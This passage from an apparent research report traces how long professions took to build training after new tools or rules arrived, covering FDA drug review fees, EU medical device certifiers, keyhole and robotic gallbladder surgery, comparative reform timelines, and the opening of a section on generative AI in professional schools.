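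Nobody has settled whether dependence on fees made the FDA too friendly to companies. A company generally pays to apply whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so a single approval earns the agency nothing extra. The pressure is indirect, because Congress has to renew the programme every five years, the FDA develops the goals in talks that include the industry, and without the fees it would have to dismiss reviewers. GAO's *FDA User Fees* (1994) warned that the measures in the law would not be enough to show the effect on public health.

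Until 2002 the FDA could not spend user fees on monitoring drugs already on sale, according to the Cato Institute's *How Have User Fees Affected FDA*. This was the clearest fault in the fee program, because faster approval makes that monitoring more important. The 2002 renewal provided about $71 million over five years for 100 more safety staff.

### Europe's device certifiers

In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies check riskier medical devices, such as pacemakers and hip joints, before companies can sell them. National governments authorise these bodies, and manufacturers choose and pay them. Confidence in the system fell after 2010, when French inspectors discovered that the manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. A notified body had certified the company's quality system for years.

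The EU adopted a stricter regulation in 2017. It required manufacturers to have stronger clinical evidence and to get new certificates for devices already on the market. Notified bodies had to reapply for authorisation and show that they employed qualified people. A reviewer of a device's technical file generally needs a degree and four years of relevant work, including two with the kind of technology under review.

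More than fifty bodies had certified devices under the old rules. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), from the bodies' trade association, counts only 18 authorised under the new rules in 2020, with those rules due to apply from May 2021. Some of the old bodies chose not to continue, and the rest had to wait for authorisation. The officials who assess the bodies were also a bottleneck. The average authorisation took 842 days, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023).

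| Date | Authorised bodies | Applications so far | Certificates so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 18 (2020) | 1,840 | 224 |
| October 2022 | 36 (2022) | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| October 2023 | 42 (2023) | 17,846 | 5,599 |
| February 2026 | 52 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

The figures for applications and certificates come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveys every notified body for the Commission.

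By late 2022 more than 21,000 old certificates were due to expire before the end of May 2024, most of them in the last five months. The notified bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 new ones by then. Manufacturers without a valid certificate would have had to stop selling, and hospitals could have run short of devices that nobody had found to be unsafe. The Commission proposed an extension on 6 January 2023, without its usual impact assessment because the matter was urgent. The change took effect on 20 March. Higher-risk devices now have until December 2027 and the rest until December 2028, provided their makers had already begun the process.

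The bodies' forecast was slightly pessimistic. They had issued 6,978 certificates by February 2024 and 8,900 by June, but that was still less than half of what the old deadline required. The extension lets devices approved under rules the EU considered too weak stay on sale for up to seven and a half years after the stricter rules began to apply, and nobody has measured how much this harms patients.

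The shortage of experts was only part of the problem, because many manufacturers were not ready. In February 2026 only 14 of the 52 bodies said that more than half of the applications they received were complete. The bodies gave their own lack of resources as a reason for 30 refusals, incomplete paperwork for 131, and products outside the range they could certify for 156. These figures understate the shortage, though, because a body with too few experts can accept a client and make it wait.

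Most bodies certified a manufacturer's quality system 13 to 18 months after signing the contract. When the certificate also covered a product, about four in ten bodies took longer. At the end of 2025 the bodies had 6,198 full-time-equivalent staff, 4,897 of whom assessed devices and manufacturers, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute. They issued about 6,700 certificates in the year to February 2026, including those for laboratory tests, or roughly 1.4 per assessor. This ratio doesn't measure assessors' full workload, because they also inspect existing clients and approve changes to certified products, but it shows why a small shortage of staff can produce a long queue.

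Capacity has also stopped growing quickly. Total staff fell by 1 per cent in the second half of 2025. The total number of certificates issued rose by 45 per cent that year after doubling the year before, according to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. The bodies issued about 5,600 certificates in 2024 and 5,200 in 2025. At their pace in the year to February 2026, they would need more than two years to work through the applications they already hold. A consultancy's study for the Commission found that over half of the EU's device companies had cut their product ranges to cope with the rules.

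The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) describes the repeated extensions as only a short-term solution and would simplify the rules. Lawmakers had not adopted it by September 2026. The EU's AI Act also relies on notified bodies to check some high-risk products, but the EU has since postponed the relevant duties.

### The five dates

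Computer auditing had a training lag of about 39 years, the longest so far. Drug review and device certification fit the scheme badly because neither had a new tool with a clear arrival date.

| Date | Computer auditing | US drug review | EU device certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | About 1965: many companies keep accounts on computers | 1962: law requires proof that new drugs work (a substitute date) | 2017: stricter regulation (a substitute date) |
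| First organised course | 1970s | Unknown | Unknown |
| Common standard | 1975: Control Objectives | Unknown | 2017: minimum qualifications for staff |
| Requirement | 2004: audits must cover computer controls | None, only a target of 10% of working time | 2017: bodies need qualified staff before authorisation |
| Coverage | Unknown | Unknown | From the start, in authorised bodies |
| Training lag | About 39 years | No end date | None on paper |
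| From law to enough capacity | About 2 years | About 6 years | At least 10 years |

The last row gives the time from the law that created the demand or provided the money until inspectors could roughly keep up. For drug review, that is 1992 to 1998, when approval times for standard drugs reached 13 months. For devices, the period runs to the end of 2027, when the first extended deadline falls.

On paper, the device certifiers did best because every authorised body had to have qualified staff from the first day, but the delay showed up as a queue. Sarbanes-Oxley produced a working system much faster because auditors had already been training for thirty years, although the law barely required it. An equally strict law in 1975 would probably have run into the same trouble as the European one.

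### Who pays the inspectors

Companies paid for the inspection in all three cases, but not all of them could choose their inspector. A listed company chooses its auditor and a device maker chooses its notified body, so either can look for a more lenient one. A drug company can't choose its FDA reviewer, so its fees are less of a threat to the reviewer's independence.

Steady demand can eventually produce a large supply of inspectors. Brundage and colleagues cite the laboratories that test consumer products, where one organisation's safety mark now appears on 22 billion products a year. They add that legal mandates were often needed to get every company to take part, and that a few large organisations dominate the business because accreditation, equipment and field staff are cheaper to share across many kinds of product. Device certification is already similarly concentrated. Of Team-NB's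 41 members, two have issued more than 1,000 certificates each and 33 have issued fewer than 300. The number of authorised bodies is therefore a poor measure of capacity, which depends heavily on whether a few big ones can hire.

Brundage and colleagues also argue that governments struggle to match private salaries and keep specialists, and they conclude that private auditors under public oversight should do most of the auditing. The FDA's staff losses support the argument about salaries. The conclusion about private auditors is less certain, because Europe's notified bodies are private and charge for their work, yet they still built up a queue of several years.

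A regulator without enough experts may also hand the work to the company it regulates. The US aviation regulator did this with Boeing, which eventually certified 96 per cent of the 737 MAX's parts itself, according to Brundage and colleagues. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of the Boeing employees who acted for the regulator reported undue pressure from managers, and 29 per cent feared the consequences of raising safety concerns. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. In 2020 Congress limited how far a manufacturer could certify its own safety-critical systems.

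## Keyhole surgery, 1987 to today

When keyhole gallbladder removal appeared in the late 1980s, a licensed American surgeon could take a course lasting a few days and begin offering the operation if the local hospital agreed. Surgeons did not have to wait for qualified examiners, as medical device manufacturers in Europe did. By 1992 or 1993, about 80 per cent of American gallbladder removals used the keyhole method. A national test of keyhole skills became compulsory for trainees only in the 2009–10 academic year.

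### Operating from a screen

The gallbladder is a small pouch under the liver that stores bile. Stones inside it can cause severe pain and infection, and the usual cure is to remove the gallbladder. For a century surgeons did this through a cut several inches long, which let them see and handle the organ directly. In the keyhole, or laparoscopic, operation, the surgeon inflates the abdomen with carbon dioxide and passes four tubes through its wall, each 5 to 10 millimetres wide. One tube holds a telescope with a video camera and the others hold long instruments. The surgeon clips and cuts the gallbladder's duct and artery, frees the organ from the liver, and pulls it out at the navel.

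Tang (2020), in *Technological Change in “Ordinary Medicine”*, a history of the operation, describes how it changed the basic motions of surgery. Surgeons watched a screen instead of the patient and felt the tissue only through the instruments. Each instrument pivots where it passes through the skin, so its tip moves the opposite way to the hand. The flat picture made depth hard to judge. Gibbs and Auerbach, in *Learning Curves for New Procedures*, a review for the US government, consider the loss of touch the main reason the technique is hard to learn.

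The worst common mistake is to clip or cut the wrong duct. The gallbladder's own duct joins the common bile duct, which the patient needs to carry bile from the liver to the gut, and a surgeon can confuse the two. At a hospital in Ludwigshafen, Germany, a surgeon cut right through a patient's common bile duct, and nobody noticed until blood tests were abnormal the next day. The patient needed a second operation to connect the liver's ducts directly to the bowel.

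### Why it spread so fast

The German surgeon Erich Mühe removed a gallbladder by keyhole surgery in 1985, and Philippe Mouret of Lyon did the first such operation with video in 1987, according to *A History of Cholecystectomy* (Anwar and Pappas, 2026). American surgeons followed in 1988, though accounts differ on who was first. In 1989 an American surgical society left the French surgeon Jacques Périssat out of the main programme of its meeting in Louisville, Kentucky, so he showed a videotape of the operation at a remote booth in the exhibition area. It drew a bigger audience than the lectures, according to *Educational Scoring System in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Reitano, Famularo and colleagues, 2023).

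Keyhole gallbladder removal let patients leave hospital sooner, which reduced costs. Terblanche (1991), in *Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, an editorial written while the method was still spreading, expected them to return to work within a week instead of the usual six. Hospitals and surgeons advertised the operation heavily, and Tang argues that this created much of the demand. Gallbladder removal was the general surgeon's most common operation, so surgeons who didn't offer the keyhole version could lose referrals to colleagues who did. University hospitals, which normally teach new techniques, were late to adopt it. Some prohibited the operation at first, and most of the early American cases took place elsewhere, according to *Laparoscopic and Robot-Assisted Hepatic Surgery*.

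The evidence also came late. In *Laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (JAMA, March 1991), an expert panel judged the operation safe and effective but acknowledged that no trial had compared it with open surgery. The first randomised trial to show better results from keyhole surgery appeared in 1992. By then such trials were hard to run, because few patients would accept a chance of getting the open operation.

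### Short courses and injured bile ducts

An estimated 15,000 American surgeons trained in the operation between 1990 and 1992 (Deziel, *Laparoscopic General Surgery*, 1995). Most early adopters learned it in courses of one to three days, often without supervised operations afterwards (Nezhat, Page and colleagues, *The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives*, 2026). A typical course included practice on animals. In the fuller sequence that Gibbs and Auerbach describe, the surgeon then assisted a colleague and operated under an expert's supervision before operating alone. Operating under supervision was the easiest step to skip, because experts were scarce. By early 1990 three of the pioneers had done only about 740 of the operations between them.

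Nezhat and colleagues put the rate of bile duct injury below 0.2 per cent in open surgery and at 0.5 to 1.5 per cent in early keyhole series. Their review is partly a tribute to its first author, a pioneer of video surgery, but other sources support the figures. Deziel gives about 0.5 per cent for early keyhole surgery, two to five times the usual rate for open surgery. A 1993 statement from the US National Institutes of Health, cited by Tang, puts the risk at up to 0.5 per cent for keyhole surgery and 0.2 per cent for open surgery.

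That difference is 0.3 percentage points. American surgeons removed about 600,000 gallbladders in 1991, so if four-fifths of the operations were keyhole, there would be about 1,400 extra injuries a year. This is a rough estimate and probably too low, because much of the data came from surgeons reporting their own results.

The operation still helped most patients. The Gray Sheet's *Cholecystectomy Mortality Rate in Maryland Drops 33%* reports that the state's death rate for all gallbladder removals fell from 0.84 per cent in 1989 to 0.56 per cent in 1992. Some of that fall probably came from a change in the patients, because operations per person rose by 28 per cent and people with milder symptoms may have come forward. Since more people had surgery, total deaths fell by much less than a third, if at all.

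Bile duct injuries did not rise at every hospital that adopted keyhole surgery. *Complications After Laparoscopic and Conventional Cholecystectomy* (Brune, Schönleben and Omran, 1994) compared 800 keyhole operations at the Ludwigshafen hospital with 748 earlier open ones and found two bile duct injuries in each group. The hospital had restricted the keyhole operation to six surgeons, whereas 18 trainees had done most of the open ones. Two injuries in each group are too few to prove the methods equally safe, and the surgeons avoided difficult cases at first. The hospital still had a learning period, in which complications of all kinds fell from 13.3 per cent of the first 30 keyhole patients to 7.5 per cent of the next 40 and 2 per cent of the rest, though the first two figures represent only four and three patients.

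### How many operations it takes to learn

Gibbs and Auerbach reviewed studies of the learning curve, meaning how results improve as a surgeon does more operations. The largest study covered more than 8,000 keyhole gallbladder removals with 15 bile duct injuries. Only the surgeon's experience with the operation predicted an injury, and 90 per cent of injuries fell within a surgeon's first 30 cases, according to the statistical model. Younger surgeons and those in bigger practices learned no faster than others. In an anonymous Belgian survey, surgeons who had done fewer than 50 of the operations injured the bile duct in 1.3 per cent of cases, against 0.35 per cent for those who had done more.

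If each of the 15,000 newly trained American surgeons needed 30 operations to get through the risky period, they operated on 450,000 patients during it. Every surgeon has to have a first patient, but a supervisor can make that operation much safer.

The best evidence on supervision comes from Japan. Eight surgeons did ten supervised operations as part of their training, and another eight had only two observed sessions. Over the next 21 months, the first group reported major complications in 0.5 per cent of patients and the second in 2 per cent. The fourfold difference is uncertain because only sixteen surgeons took part and they reported their own results, but it fits the other findings. American urologists who sought no more training after a two-day keyhole course were three times as likely to have at least one complication as those who sought more.

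Giving each of 15,000 surgeons ten supervised operations over three years would have required 50,000 supervised operations a year. If an expert could supervise 200 a year, the country would have needed 250 experts. It probably had far fewer in 1989 but might have had enough by 1991 or 1992, so proper supervision would have slowed the operation's spread by a few years at most. Patients who had open surgery in the meantime would have had a longer and more painful recovery.

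Experience in open surgery helped less than surgeons might have expected. In one study, senior surgeons had about as many complications as final-year trainees when both were learning the keyhole method, even though the trainees had the more complex patients. Skill also transferred poorly from one keyhole operation to another. Surgeons needed about 15 to 20 cases to become proficient at removing gallbladders, and most of those who then took up a keyhole operation for acid reflux needed another 25 to 30.

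Those thresholds are uncertain, partly because studies count different outcomes. Reitano and colleagues list published estimates for the gallbladder operation of 20, 50 and 200 cases. The highest took account of operating time, complications, readmissions and switches to open surgery, while the estimate of 50 counted only bile duct injuries. A hospital setting a minimum number of cases therefore has to decide first what it is trying to prevent. Even surgeons with more than 100 cases injured bile ducts, often because they misread what they saw on the screen.

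### From guidelines to a test

A medical licence lets an American doctor perform any operation, so in practice hospitals control who operates by granting surgeons "privileges" for each type of operation. The American College of Surgeons issued a statement on the keyhole method in 1990, and by March 1991 the Society of American Gastrointestinal Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) had set minimum criteria for hospitals to use, including full training as a general surgeon and instruction in the technique. Hospitals could ignore these criteria, and about a decade later Gibbs and Auerbach could not tell how much influence such guidelines had.

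In 1992, after several deaths and serious complications, New York's health department sent hospitals a memorandum calling for strict, specific criteria. Anwar and Pappas describe the SAGES guidelines as a response to this memorandum, but the JAMA assessment shows that the SAGES criteria came first.

Training programmes did the most to solve the problem. By about 2001, every US general surgery residency (hospital training after medical school) taught the keyhole method, and the typical graduate had done more than 50 gallbladder removals with it. Trainees' average number of keyhole operations of all kinds rose from 23.6 in 1999–2000 to 135.6 in 2017–18.

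A common test came in 2004, when SAGES and the American College of Surgeons launched Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery (FLS), which combines teaching modules with an examination of knowledge and manual skill. Candidates do five tasks inside a box trainer, a closed box with a camera and real instruments. They move pegs, cut out a pattern, tie a loop and sew in two ways. Like the Link trainer for pilots, the box lets beginners make mistakes without hurting anyone.

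The American Board of Surgery, which certifies surgeons, announced in 2008 that it would require the test. According to the American College of Surgeons (2012), the rule took effect in the 2009–10 academic year, and trainees had to pass FLS before taking the board's written examination. The two societies only recommended the test for surgeons already in practice. Board certification is voluntary, according to the board's *Booklet of Information* (2025), and the board leaves local bodies to decide who may operate.

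Bile duct injuries have become much rarer since the early years. *Bile Duct Injury During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a study from Queensland, cites recent large series with rates of 0.08 to 0.3 per cent, although the injuries that do occur may be more severe than those in open surgery. The test probably explains only a small part of the decline, because trainees were learning the operation under supervision years before it existed, and from 1995 surgeons had a published method for identifying the gallbladder's duct and artery before cutting.

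### Practising only for the test

The Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery (FLS) test may now limit what trainees practise. Falco, Dunaway and colleagues (2025), in *We're talking about practice*, surveyed surgical trainees at three US military programmes. Fourteen of the 31 who replied had passed FLS, all at the first attempt. Five of them had practised regularly on a simulator before the test, and only one still did afterwards. Nearly half of all 31 practised nothing beyond the five tested tasks, and only ten thought those skills carried over to complex operations.

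The survey was small, with a 35 per cent response rate, and military hospitals may differ from others. Stopping may not be a mistake either, since a trainee who does more than a hundred real operations may learn more from them than from moving pegs. But trainees in the survey wanted more simulator work, particularly on difficult skills such as sewing from awkward angles. *Sharper Skills* (Falco, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 of 21 trainees at one of the same hospitals had never had a coached simulator session. An examination makes trainees practise, but hospitals still have to provide teachers if they want trainees to practise harder skills.

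### Robotic surgery

In robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console and controls instruments held by mechanical arms. The console restores a sense of depth, and the instruments bend like a wrist. American surgeons' use of robots to remove gallbladders grew more than thirtyfold in about a decade. Some surgeons expected the robot to make the operation safer, and some wanted to practice with it on a familiar procedure before attempting harder ones.

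*Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* (Sheetz, Thumma and colleagues, 2024) used 2010 to 2019 records of 637,765 patients in Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for older people. About 15,000 had the robotic operation. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found more bile duct injuries with the robot than with ordinary keyhole surgery, and critics replied that its figures included too many beginners. So the researchers put each surgeon's robotic cases in date order and estimated the injury rate at each level of experience, adjusting for differences between patients and hospitals.

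The critics were right that experience mattered, but few surgeons were getting enough. Injuries became less common as surgeons did more robotic cases, but the rate matched that of ordinary keyhole surgery only after 300 to 450 cases. Of the 4,443 surgeons in the data, 87 per cent had done fewer than ten, a pace at which most would retire long before they caught up.

The exact threshold is uncertain because so few surgeons had done hundreds of cases, and those who had may differ from the rest. Patients who had robotic surgery may also have differed from the others in unrecorded ways, though overall complication rates were nearly the same, at 21.8 per cent with the robot and 21.5 per cent without. Most of these surgeons would not have met even a threshold of 50 cases.

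Using robotic gallbladder removal as practice for other robotic operations is harder to defend than the early keyhole courses were. Patients in 1990 accepted a higher risk of injury in exchange for a much faster recovery. Patients who have the robotic version would otherwise have had keyhole surgery, so they have far less to gain, and the surgeon gets much of the benefit.

Robotic surgery has spread faster than training in it has improved. According to *Teaching modern pancreatic surgery*, only 68 per cent of surveyed US residency programmes had a structured robotic curriculum, and trainees often got little time at the console. The board's rules for 2025–26 still require FLS but include no equivalent test for robotic surgery. Surgeons learned from the 1990s that they should train newcomers in keyhole surgery, but they did not establish a general rule that training should come before a new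 tool spreads.

### The five dates

Keyhole gallbladder surgery had a training lag of about twenty years in the United States.

| Date | Keyhole gallbladder surgery | Robotic gallbladder surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 1989: spreads beyond the pioneers | About 2010: spreads beyond specialist centres |
| First organised course | 1990 at the latest | Unknown |
| Common standard | 1991 at the latest: SAGES criteria | Unknown |
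| Requirement | 2009: FLS for board candidates | None in the board's 2025–26 rules |
| Coverage | About 2001 at the latest for basic training | Unknown |
| Training lag | 20 years | No end date after more than 15 years |

The requirement date is debatable. Using the date of New York's memorandum would cut the lag to three years, but the memorandum applied to one state and called on hospitals to act. Using the date when every residency taught the method would make the lag about twelve years.

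Training in keyhole surgery spread through the profession before the requirement because surgeons had retrained themselves. Gibbs and Auerbach report that by about 2001 nearly all general surgeons who had qualified too early to learn the method as trainees had taken some course in it, though a course could be as short as two or three days. A much smaller share of surgeons has passed the FLS test. If only new surgeons take it and surgical careers last 35 years, those who have passed will not make up half of the profession until about 2027.

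## How long past reforms took, and what drove them

Keyhole surgery's twenty-year lag is typical. In the seven cases that ended in a general training requirement, the lag ranged from about four years to 39, with a median of 20.

| Case | Arrival | First organised course | Common standard | Requirement | Coverage | Lag (years) | Main driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline instrument flying | About 1928 | 1930 at the latest | 1932 at the latest | 1932 at the latest | Unknown | About 4 | Cost of cancelled flights |
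| Army instrument flying | About 1928 | 1930 | 1943 | 1943 | 1948 at the latest | 15 | Air mail deaths, then war |
| Laboratory medicine | 1893 | 1878 | 1905 | 1912 | About 1933 | 19 | State boards' use of one council's ratings |
| Airline crew teamwork | 1978 | 1981 | 1990 | 1998 | 1998 at the latest | 20 | Federal regulator |
| Keyhole surgery | 1989 | 1990 at the latest | 1991 at the latest | 2009 | About 2001 for basic training | 20 | Hospital training programmes, then the certifying board |
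| Reactor accidents | 1957 | 1980 | 1985 | 1987 | About 1991 | 30 | Three Mile Island |
| Computer auditing | About 1965 | 1970s | 1975 | 2004 | Unknown | 39 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act |
| Security specialists | 1988 | 1999 at the latest | 1994 | 2005, US Defense Department only | Unknown | 17 in the department, no end date elsewhere | Military employer |
| Programmers | 1955 | 1955 | 1968 | None | Unknown | No end date | One employer's needs |
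| Robotic surgery | About 2010 | Unknown | Unknown | None | Unknown | No end date | None yet |
| EU device certifiers | 2017 | Unknown | 2017 | 2017 | From the start | None on paper | Law |
| US drug reviewers | 1962 | Unknown | Unknown | None | Unknown | No end date | Company fees |

The median excludes device certifiers and drug reviewers because no new tool prompted their reforms. Security specialists, programmers and robotic surgeons still have no general requirement, and leaving them out makes the professions look faster than they were. Counting their lags as unfinished puts the median between 20 and 25 years, depending on how long robotic surgery goes without a compulsory test.

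The choice of dates matters less. If the Army's requirement is dated to its 1935 flight tests, and keyhole surgery's to about 2001, when every residency taught the method, the median is 19 years. But these cases weren't chosen at random, so the median describes them and doesn't give the odds for another profession.

The order changes a great deal if professions are ranked by the time to their first organised course. The median is two years across the nine cases with a usable date. Laboratory medicine comes first, because its teaching laboratories opened 15 years before most doctors could use the results. Programmers move close to the top because their courses began at once. Reactor operators drop to last, because plants had run for 23 years before the regulator told them to teach staff how to limit core damage.

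Most of the delay therefore came after the first course. In five of the seven cases with a general requirement, the requirement came more than ten years after that course. The date of the first course also makes a profession look faster than it was, because one willing teacher is enough to start a course. The Air Corps had a course in 1930, but its new pilots still didn't trust their instruments in 1942.

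### The 17-year estimate

Medical researchers often write that evidence takes 17 years to reach practice, which sounds like confirmation of a lag of about 20 years. They usually cite Balas and Boren (2000). In *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025) looked at 135 recent articles citing that paper. Seventy-seven repeated the 17-year figure, and another 28 cited the paper to show that change takes too long.

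Balas and Boren reached 17 years by adding up average durations for separate stages, taken from separate studies. One of those studies gave a range of 6 to 13 years, and using the full range gives a total of 17 to 23 years. They also made their own estimate for nine areas of medicine. Use of a proven practice rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year, so reaching half of patients would take 15.6 years (50 divided by 3.2). That includes 6.3 years for the finding to reach reviews and textbooks and 9.3 years for doctors to act on it.

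Other estimates vary widely. *So what?*, an article on research into putting evidence into practice, reports that five cancer-control measures took between 13 years (advice to stop smoking) and 21 years (mammography), with an average of 15. Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues (2026), in *Does It Really Take 17 Years for Clinical Trial Results to Reach*, list one study in which the time from publication to a guideline ranged from 0 to 49 years, with a median of 8. They plan to measure the delay again by tracing 159 articles on trials of anaemia drugs for kidney patients. Their sample includes only trials known to have reached a guideline, much as histories of training tend to include only occupations that reformed.

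The two lags also cover different periods, since the medical figure measures the time from a finding to its use and a training lag starts when use begins. Keyhole surgery spread before most of the evidence on it was available, and its compulsory test came long afterwards.

Thomson and colleagues add that nobody has established the right speed, and that a deliberate delay can leave time for useful changes. In training, for example, if a 1935 rule had fixed exactly how Army pilots should fly on instruments, it would have locked in a technique that the artificial horizon was about to replace.

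### Testing the drivers

Each of the six usual explanations for reform has a case in its favour and a case against it.

| Driver | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Visible disaster | Three Mile Island: a new industry institute in nine months | Equity Funding fraud, 1973: audits did not have to cover computer controls for another 31 years |
| Legal or insurance requirement | Sarbanes-Oxley: audit firms ready in about two years | EU device rules: more than two years' work still queued in early 2026, nearly nine years after the law |
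| Outside money | Rockefeller money for full-time teachers at Johns Hopkins | Drug review fees: far more staff, but some reviewers skipped training to meet deadlines |
| Single accrediting body | US medicine: one council's ratings decided which diplomas led to a licence | American Board of Surgery: no keyhole test until 2009, and none yet for robots |
| Cheap way to practise | Link trainer: up to 40 hours for each Army student by 1947 | Keyhole box trainer: one of 14 surveyed trainees kept practising regularly after passing the test |
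| Single dominant employer | System Development Corporation: 700 programmers trained in about two years | US Army: 15 years to require instrument training, against the airlines' four |

The median lag was 25 years in the four cases where a disaster or scandal came before the requirement (Army flying, crew teamwork, reactors and auditing), and 19 years in the other three. The most likely reason for the difference is that late training partly explains the disasters, since a profession that trains its people early may never have one, and waiting for decades leaves more time for one to happen. Measured from the disaster instead, the delay ranged from about three years after Enron's collapse to twenty after the Portland crash.

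The legal explanation is partly circular, because a training lag is defined as ending when training becomes a requirement. A better test is how soon a law produces competent people. Sarbanes-Oxley did so quickly because it could draw on an established body of computer auditors, while the European device rules had no comparable supply of qualified people. A law can also take years to have an effect. In 1982 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to deal with training, but the binding rule came only in 1993. No insurer imposed the requirement in any of these cases, so they don't show whether insurance would work.

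A single employer or certifying body can change training quickly if it chooses to, but nothing forces it to. The Army could have ordered its pilots into instrument training in 1930. It had little reason to, because waiting for clear weather hurt it far less than it hurt an airline.

That contrast suggests a seventh driver, which is whether the people who decide on training also suffer when it is poor. Badly trained programmers would have left the System Development Corporation with software that didn't run, and the power companies shared a reputation that poor training could damage. In keyhole surgery, fear of losing referrals sent surgeons on short courses. They had less incentive to practise under supervision, which lagged behind, because patients bore most of the harm from an injured bile duct. This explanation fits the cases partly because it came from them. With seven completed reforms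 and at least seven possible causes, often several at once, nobody can separate the effects of each cause with any confidence.

### Who changes a course

A requirement sets what a course must cover, but a teacher still has to rewrite the lectures. *The Education-Innovation Gap* (Biasi and Ma, 2022) measures how closely university teaching follows new research. It compares syllabuses for about 540,000 courses at 800 US institutions between 1998 and 2018 with the titles, abstracts and keywords of more than 20 million academic articles.

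Their method starts by counting the terms in each document that refer to knowledge or skills. Terms that few earlier documents used get more weight, so "machine learning" counted for a lot in a syllabus from the early 2000s, while a staple such as "ordinary least squares" counts for little. A formula then scores the similarity of each syllabus to each article from 0 to 1. The gap is a ratio of two averages:

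Gap = 100 × (similarity to articles 13–15 years old) ÷ (similarity to articles 1–3 years old)

A syllabus that scores 0.019 against the older articles and 0.020 against the recent ones has a gap of 95. A larger gap means more dated teaching. In 2020, for example, a programming course based on Visual Basic, a language from 1991, would have had a larger gap than one based on Julia, a newer language.

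The average gap between course content and current research was 95.3. Moving a syllabus from the most dated quarter of courses to the most current quarter would mean replacing at least half of its content. Schools accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in the gap, while individual instructors accounted for 25 per cent. Instructors who published more research taught newer material. A course normally stayed about the same distance from current research from year to year and moved closer when a new instructor took over. But the average improvement was small, equivalent to replacing about 2 per cent of the syllabus, so waiting for teachers to retire is a poor way to update a subject.

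The sample covers only about 5 per cent of courses and overrepresents selective universities. Recent content isn't always better. Students at schools with smaller gaps were more likely to finish a doctorate and earned more, but Biasi and Ma could not assign students to courses at random, so the schools may differ in other ways. The measure would also miss most of what a pilot learns in a simulator.

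Schoolteachers controlled the pace in a similar way when pocket calculators arrived in the 1970s. Manguvo and Mafuvadze, in *A Conceptual Model of Institutional Adaptation*, describe how some teachers brought calculators into lessons while others resisted, often those whose teaching centred on working sums by hand. Later research found little evidence that calculators harmed pupils' understanding. Manguvo and Mafuvadze draw on this episode to discuss AI in medical schools, but warn that the two technologies are not equivalent, because a calculator automates a procedure and AI can also draft, reason and advise. Their analogy is a reason to expect resistance from some teachers, but medical schools can't use it to predict how long that resistance will last or whether the worries about AI will also prove unfounded.

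### Ogburn and Abbott

Sociologists have offered two broad explanations for delays like these. In the early 1920s the American William Ogburn proposed that tools and machines usually change first, and that the laws, customs and schooling built around them follow later. He called the interval a cultural lag. People keep the old rules out of habit and pressure to conform, and those who benefit from the existing arrangements defend them.

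Ogburn's main example was compensation for injured workers. Under the old law, they had to sue their employers, who had strong legal defences. He judged that American industry had become dangerous enough by some point between 1850 and 1870 to need a better system, but most industrial states adopted one only around 1915, a lag of 45 to 65 years. Using later accident rates, he estimated that about 300,000 men died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910. Once employers had to pay for injuries, they started safety campaigns, although he accepted that the laws were not the only cause. This is the closest thing here to evidence that insurance-style costs change behaviour.

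Ogburn's theory of cultural lag predicts a delay after any major new tool, but not how long it will be. Germany and Austria passed workers' compensation laws in the 1880s, about thirty years before most American states, so machinery alone can't explain the length of the American lag. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* reports that critics attacked the theory as subjective, but that it stayed popular because it let writers take sides while appearing to measure something. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, objects to the theory's causal claims, measurements and selective examples. To measure a lag, Ogburn had to decide when a reform *should* have happened. Measuring from when a tool enters ordinary practice requires less judgement, but it doesn't solve the problem of selective examples.

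In his 1988 book, Andrew Abbott, another American sociologist, describes professions competing for the right to handle particular problems. His article *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (2018), first published in 1986, calls that competition the determining fact in their history. A new technology can weaken one profession's hold on its work or create work that no profession yet controls. According to *The professions as an object of study* (2008), an essay on the book, Abbott thought a profession's strength came from abstract knowledge more than from a licence, which even beauticians could obtain. That knowledge, he argued, lets a profession redefine new problems as its own, as medicine did with alcoholism.

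Abbott's theory allows for an outcome that Ogburn's tends to miss, in which the old profession never catches up because another group takes over the task. In auditing, most accountants went decades without learning to examine computers, and a new group of specialists with its own certificate did the work for them. On this theory, a profession should reform fastest when it fears losing work to a rival, though in keyhole surgery the rivals were other surgeons. A review of Abbott's book, *The system of professions*, concludes that the theory can indicate where professions will fight over work but not who will win.

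Resistance may also depend on how the tool changes the job. In *An Institutional Taxonomy of Adoption of Innovation in the Classic Professions*, Cordasco, Gherhes and Brooks (2021) hypothesize that professionals welcome tools that speed up their existing routines and dislike those that demand new skills or take over expert tasks, but they did not test this. Army pilots who saw instruments as a crutch fit the pattern. Surgeons do not fit it well, because the keyhole method changed how they saw, touched and moved, yet most of them adopted it within a few years. They may have disliked learning to operate from a screen, but patients were asking for the operation.

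## Professional schools and generative AI, 2022–2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so by December 2026 the professions have had four years to respond. Airlines took about that long to require instrument training, and it is a fifth of the median lag in the past cases. Medicine has set July 2027 as the date for a requirement, but law, accounting and software engineering have not set one.

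Responses to generative AI take several forms, which surveys often mix together. An elective reaches only students who choose it, while a compulsory course reaches the whole class. An accreditation rule applies to every school that wants to stay accredited. Adding a topic to a licensing exam gives students a reason to learn it, because they can fail the exam.

### Medicine

Medicine has the best figures. The Association of American Medical Colleges surveys schools each year on what they teach, and its *Artificial Intelligence Curricula in U.S. and Canadian Medical Schools* (2025) compares two years of answers.

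| Medical schools | 2022–23 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the survey | 166 | 182 |
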